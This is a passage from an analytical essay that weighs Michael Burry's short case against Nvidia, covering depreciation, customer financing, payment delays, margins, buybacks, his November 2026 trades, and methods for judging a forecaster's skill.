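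Even if Burry is right about depreciation, the consequences for Nvidia are uncertain. Customers with lower profits might buy fewer chips. But if chips wear out in three years instead of six, customers will have to replace them twice as often to keep the same computing power. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI earns enough to pay for the replacements.

Demand has gone against Burry so far, since Nvidia's sales doubled in the year after the filing. But his concern was partly about who pays for the chips, and the evidence on that now supports him more than it did. Nvidia had responded that its investments in other companies were tiny compared with its revenue. By the summer of 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, Duprey reports, and had guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of obligations for companies that run AI data centers. The guarantees alone equal about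 a quarter of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027. Under some of these deals, Nvidia has to pay for part of a data center's capacity even if nobody uses it.

Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, responded to the criticism on the August call by saying, "We know some will call this circular financing." Nvidia's guarantees and investments don't make its sales false. A supplier may have good reason to help customers who have plenty of paying users but can't yet borrow cheaply. To settle whether the criticism is fair, we would need to know how much Nvidia would have sold without this support, which it doesn't disclose.

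Nvidia's customers are also paying more slowly. The average time to collect payment rose from 45 days to 60 in the second quarter of fiscal 2027 and to 64 in the third, when customers owed $81 billion. The third-quarter figures come from *“大空头”精准押中英伟达(NVDA.US)史诗级反弹后，怒批黄仁勋回归暴露软肋，突破200美元考虑重新做空* (2026), an account of Burry's newsletter by the Chinese financial site 金融界. If customers still paid in 45 days, they would have owed about $24 billion less. Nvidia attributes the latest rise to the timing of deliveries of its new chips and to longer payment terms for some customers. Longer terms are a mild form of the financing Burry warned about.

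Margins played little part in Burry's original case. In November 2026 he added that Nvidia's competitive advantage might shrink faster over the next five years than he had expected. Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January, down from 74.9% in the summer of 2026 and 73.4% in the autumn of 2025. Margins often dip while a company starts making a new product, so this drop doesn't yet support Burry's view. A margin still near 70% late in fiscal 2028, when the chips are no longer new, would be better evidence.

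Burry's accounting argument was that Nvidia had spent $112.5 billion buying back its own shares since 2018 without benefiting shareholders, because it had issued so many new ones to staff. Nvidia put the figure at $91 billion and said that he had wrongly included taxes on employees' shares. Nvidia's figure is the correct count of buybacks. But Burry's larger figure isn't meaningless, because Nvidia also spends money to limit the number of shares when it keeps some of an employee's new shares and pays the employee's tax in cash.

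The complaint that pay in shares is a real cost has held up better than the number. Nvidia began deducting that cost from its non-GAAP profit in 2026. Neither point implies that Nvidia has misstated its accounts.

### What November 2026 changed

Duprey's figures imply that the shares fell from about $226 in mid-October to $200 in early November, and then to $167 on November 12, the day Huang resigned. The first part of the fall is somewhat connected to Burry's thesis. Investors had begun to worry about the returns on AI spending and about tighter financing for data centers, according to 金融界's *低买高卖大赚，“大空头”伯里加倍做空英伟达* (2026), a Chinese report of a *Business Insider* article. Their worry shows that more people had come to share Burry's opinion, not that it was correct.

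Huang's resignation had nothing to do with depreciation or financing. After the board reinstated him, Burry wrote that his case had never assumed Huang's removal, so Huang's return didn't weaken it. That is fair, but for the same reason, the fall caused by the resignation didn't strengthen it. In the earlier calculation for skill, a success counts only because a skilled caller was more likely to achieve it. Callers with good and bad reasons for expecting Nvidia to fall were equally likely to benefit from a scandal about its chief executive, so the odds should be multiplied by 1, not by 1.4.

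The scandal may have done some of its damage because the shares were already too expensive, as Burry believed. But the loss of a founder who had led the company for more than thirty years could have hurt a reasonably priced share too.

The SEC's examination of Nvidia's accounting, which Reuters reported on November 20, could matter more. If investigators found that Nvidia had recorded revenue too early on sales it had financed itself, Burry would deserve credit. If they found a fault in something he had never mentioned, he would have been right about the share price, but for a reason he hadn't given. Nobody outside the investigation knows its subject, so the score for accounting shouldn't change for now.

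Burry also used the crisis to argue that Nvidia's dependence on one man showed how fragile its customer relationships were, and that without Huang customers would probably pay even later. The rise to 64 days can't support this argument, because the quarter had ended before Huang resigned. Now that Huang is back, the prediction about later payment no longer applies. The point about fragile relationships belongs in the log as a new claim, dated November 2026.

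Burry's trades did very well that month. On November 20 he sold half of his Nvidia puts as the shares fell, and half of the remainder after the news about the SEC, according to *“大空头”伯里完美闪避英伟达暴涨，上周五削减四分之三看跌仓位* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. He also bought some cheap calls that would pay off only after a large rise. The next trading day the shares rose 31%.

Burry acknowledged that he hadn't expected Huang's return. He bought the calls to protect against a rally from any cause, and had already written that falling markets usually include big rallies. He sold his puts on a chip-stock fund partly because options had become expensive. Both reasons were sound on the information available that Friday, and would have been even if the shares had fallen again on Monday. But the sales and purchases were one decision on one day, so they count as at most one success in his record.

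By November 25 Burry's only remaining puts were on Palantir and the insurer MetLife, according to 金融界's *“大空头”突然转向！清仓纳指看跌期权、当前几乎全面做多 英伟达交易计划曝光* (2026). He still held the Nvidia calls, which had doubled in value. The German report *Überraschung* (Werther, 2026) therefore described him as betting on a rise in Nvidia. Burry had called the options a hedge, and planned to bet against the shares again at around $200. But he had no Nvidia puts left to hedge, so the calls would gain only if the shares rose. His position now conflicts with his opinion, so a grader should record them separately.

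Burry's position had already stopped matching his opinion of Nvidia once that year. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Sells Nvidia Puts Days After Opening a Long Position* (2026) reported that in September he sold all of his Nvidia puts that expired in December 2026, because they were losing value too quickly as time passed. The shares fell sharply two months later. A forecast without a date can still come true after an option based on it has expired.

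### Rare successes with large payoffs

Burry's defenders can reply that a hit rate is the wrong measure for an investor who makes long-odds bets. If winning options pay ten times their cost, an investor breaks even when 10% of them succeed and earns an average profit of 50% when 15% do.

The arithmetic is correct. Denrell and Fang measured how often forecasters were accurate, not how much money their forecasts could have made, so their results don't contradict it. Supporting this reply would require a complete list of bets with the cost and proceeds of each, not just a few successes. By the earlier formula for the length of a record, distinguishing a 15% hit rate from a 10% one takes about 250 independent bets.

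Burry's early career offers some evidence of this kind. Michael Lewis reports in *The Big Short* (2010) that Scion gained 55% in 2001, 16% in 2002 and 50% in 2003, while the S&P 500 returned −12%, −22% and +29%. These gains came before Burry began betting against mortgages in 2005, and he made most of them by buying unpopular shares. The figures are still subject to selection bias, because Lewis probably wouldn't have written about the fund if the mortgage bet had failed. They also show skill at choosing shares to buy, which may not carry over to timing the end of a boom.

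A listener who has only Burry's public statements can't collect the large payoff anyway. Someone who sold Nvidia shares in November 2025 avoided a 29% fall, which is useful but far less than a gain of ten times the stake. Someone who bought puts needed to know which strike and expiry to choose, and the filing gave neither. For this defense to help listeners, a caller would have to publish each trade when making it and give its probability of success. "There is a 20% chance that Nvidia will halve by the end of 2027" may be a valuable forecast even though the fall probably won't happen.

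### Judging the reasoning before the outcome

Another reply is that detailed reasoning can be checked before the outcome is known. In the mortgage bet, for example, Burry read the documents behind mortgage bonds and found many loans with low introductory interest rates that would jump after about two years. Anyone could have checked in 2005 how common such loans were and when their rates would rise. The timing of the increases also implied that borrowers who couldn't afford the higher payments would begin to default by 2007.

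The case against Nvidia has fewer steps that outsiders can check, and it works only if several things are true. AI chips must lose their usefulness quickly, customers must respond by buying less, Nvidia must fail to replace those sales, and the share price must not already reflect all this. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. Extra detail makes an argument more convincing, even though each additional step it requires makes it less likely to be true.

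Some checks are already possible. Burry did poorly on the buyback figure. Another check is the rent that customers pay for three-year-old AI chips. If it stays high while newer chips are plentiful, that would support the six-year assumption, while a collapse would support Burry's estimate. High rent during a shortage is weaker evidence, because customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones.

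Researchers could test whether people can tell good reasoning from bad in advance. They could remove the callers' names from several dozen bullish and bearish arguments about different companies, ask accountants and chip engineers to rate them, and compare the ratings with what happened several years later. If the names were left in, raters might just favor a famous caller, such as the investor known from *The Big Short*. If the highly rated arguments proved right more often, that would support judging callers by their reasons.
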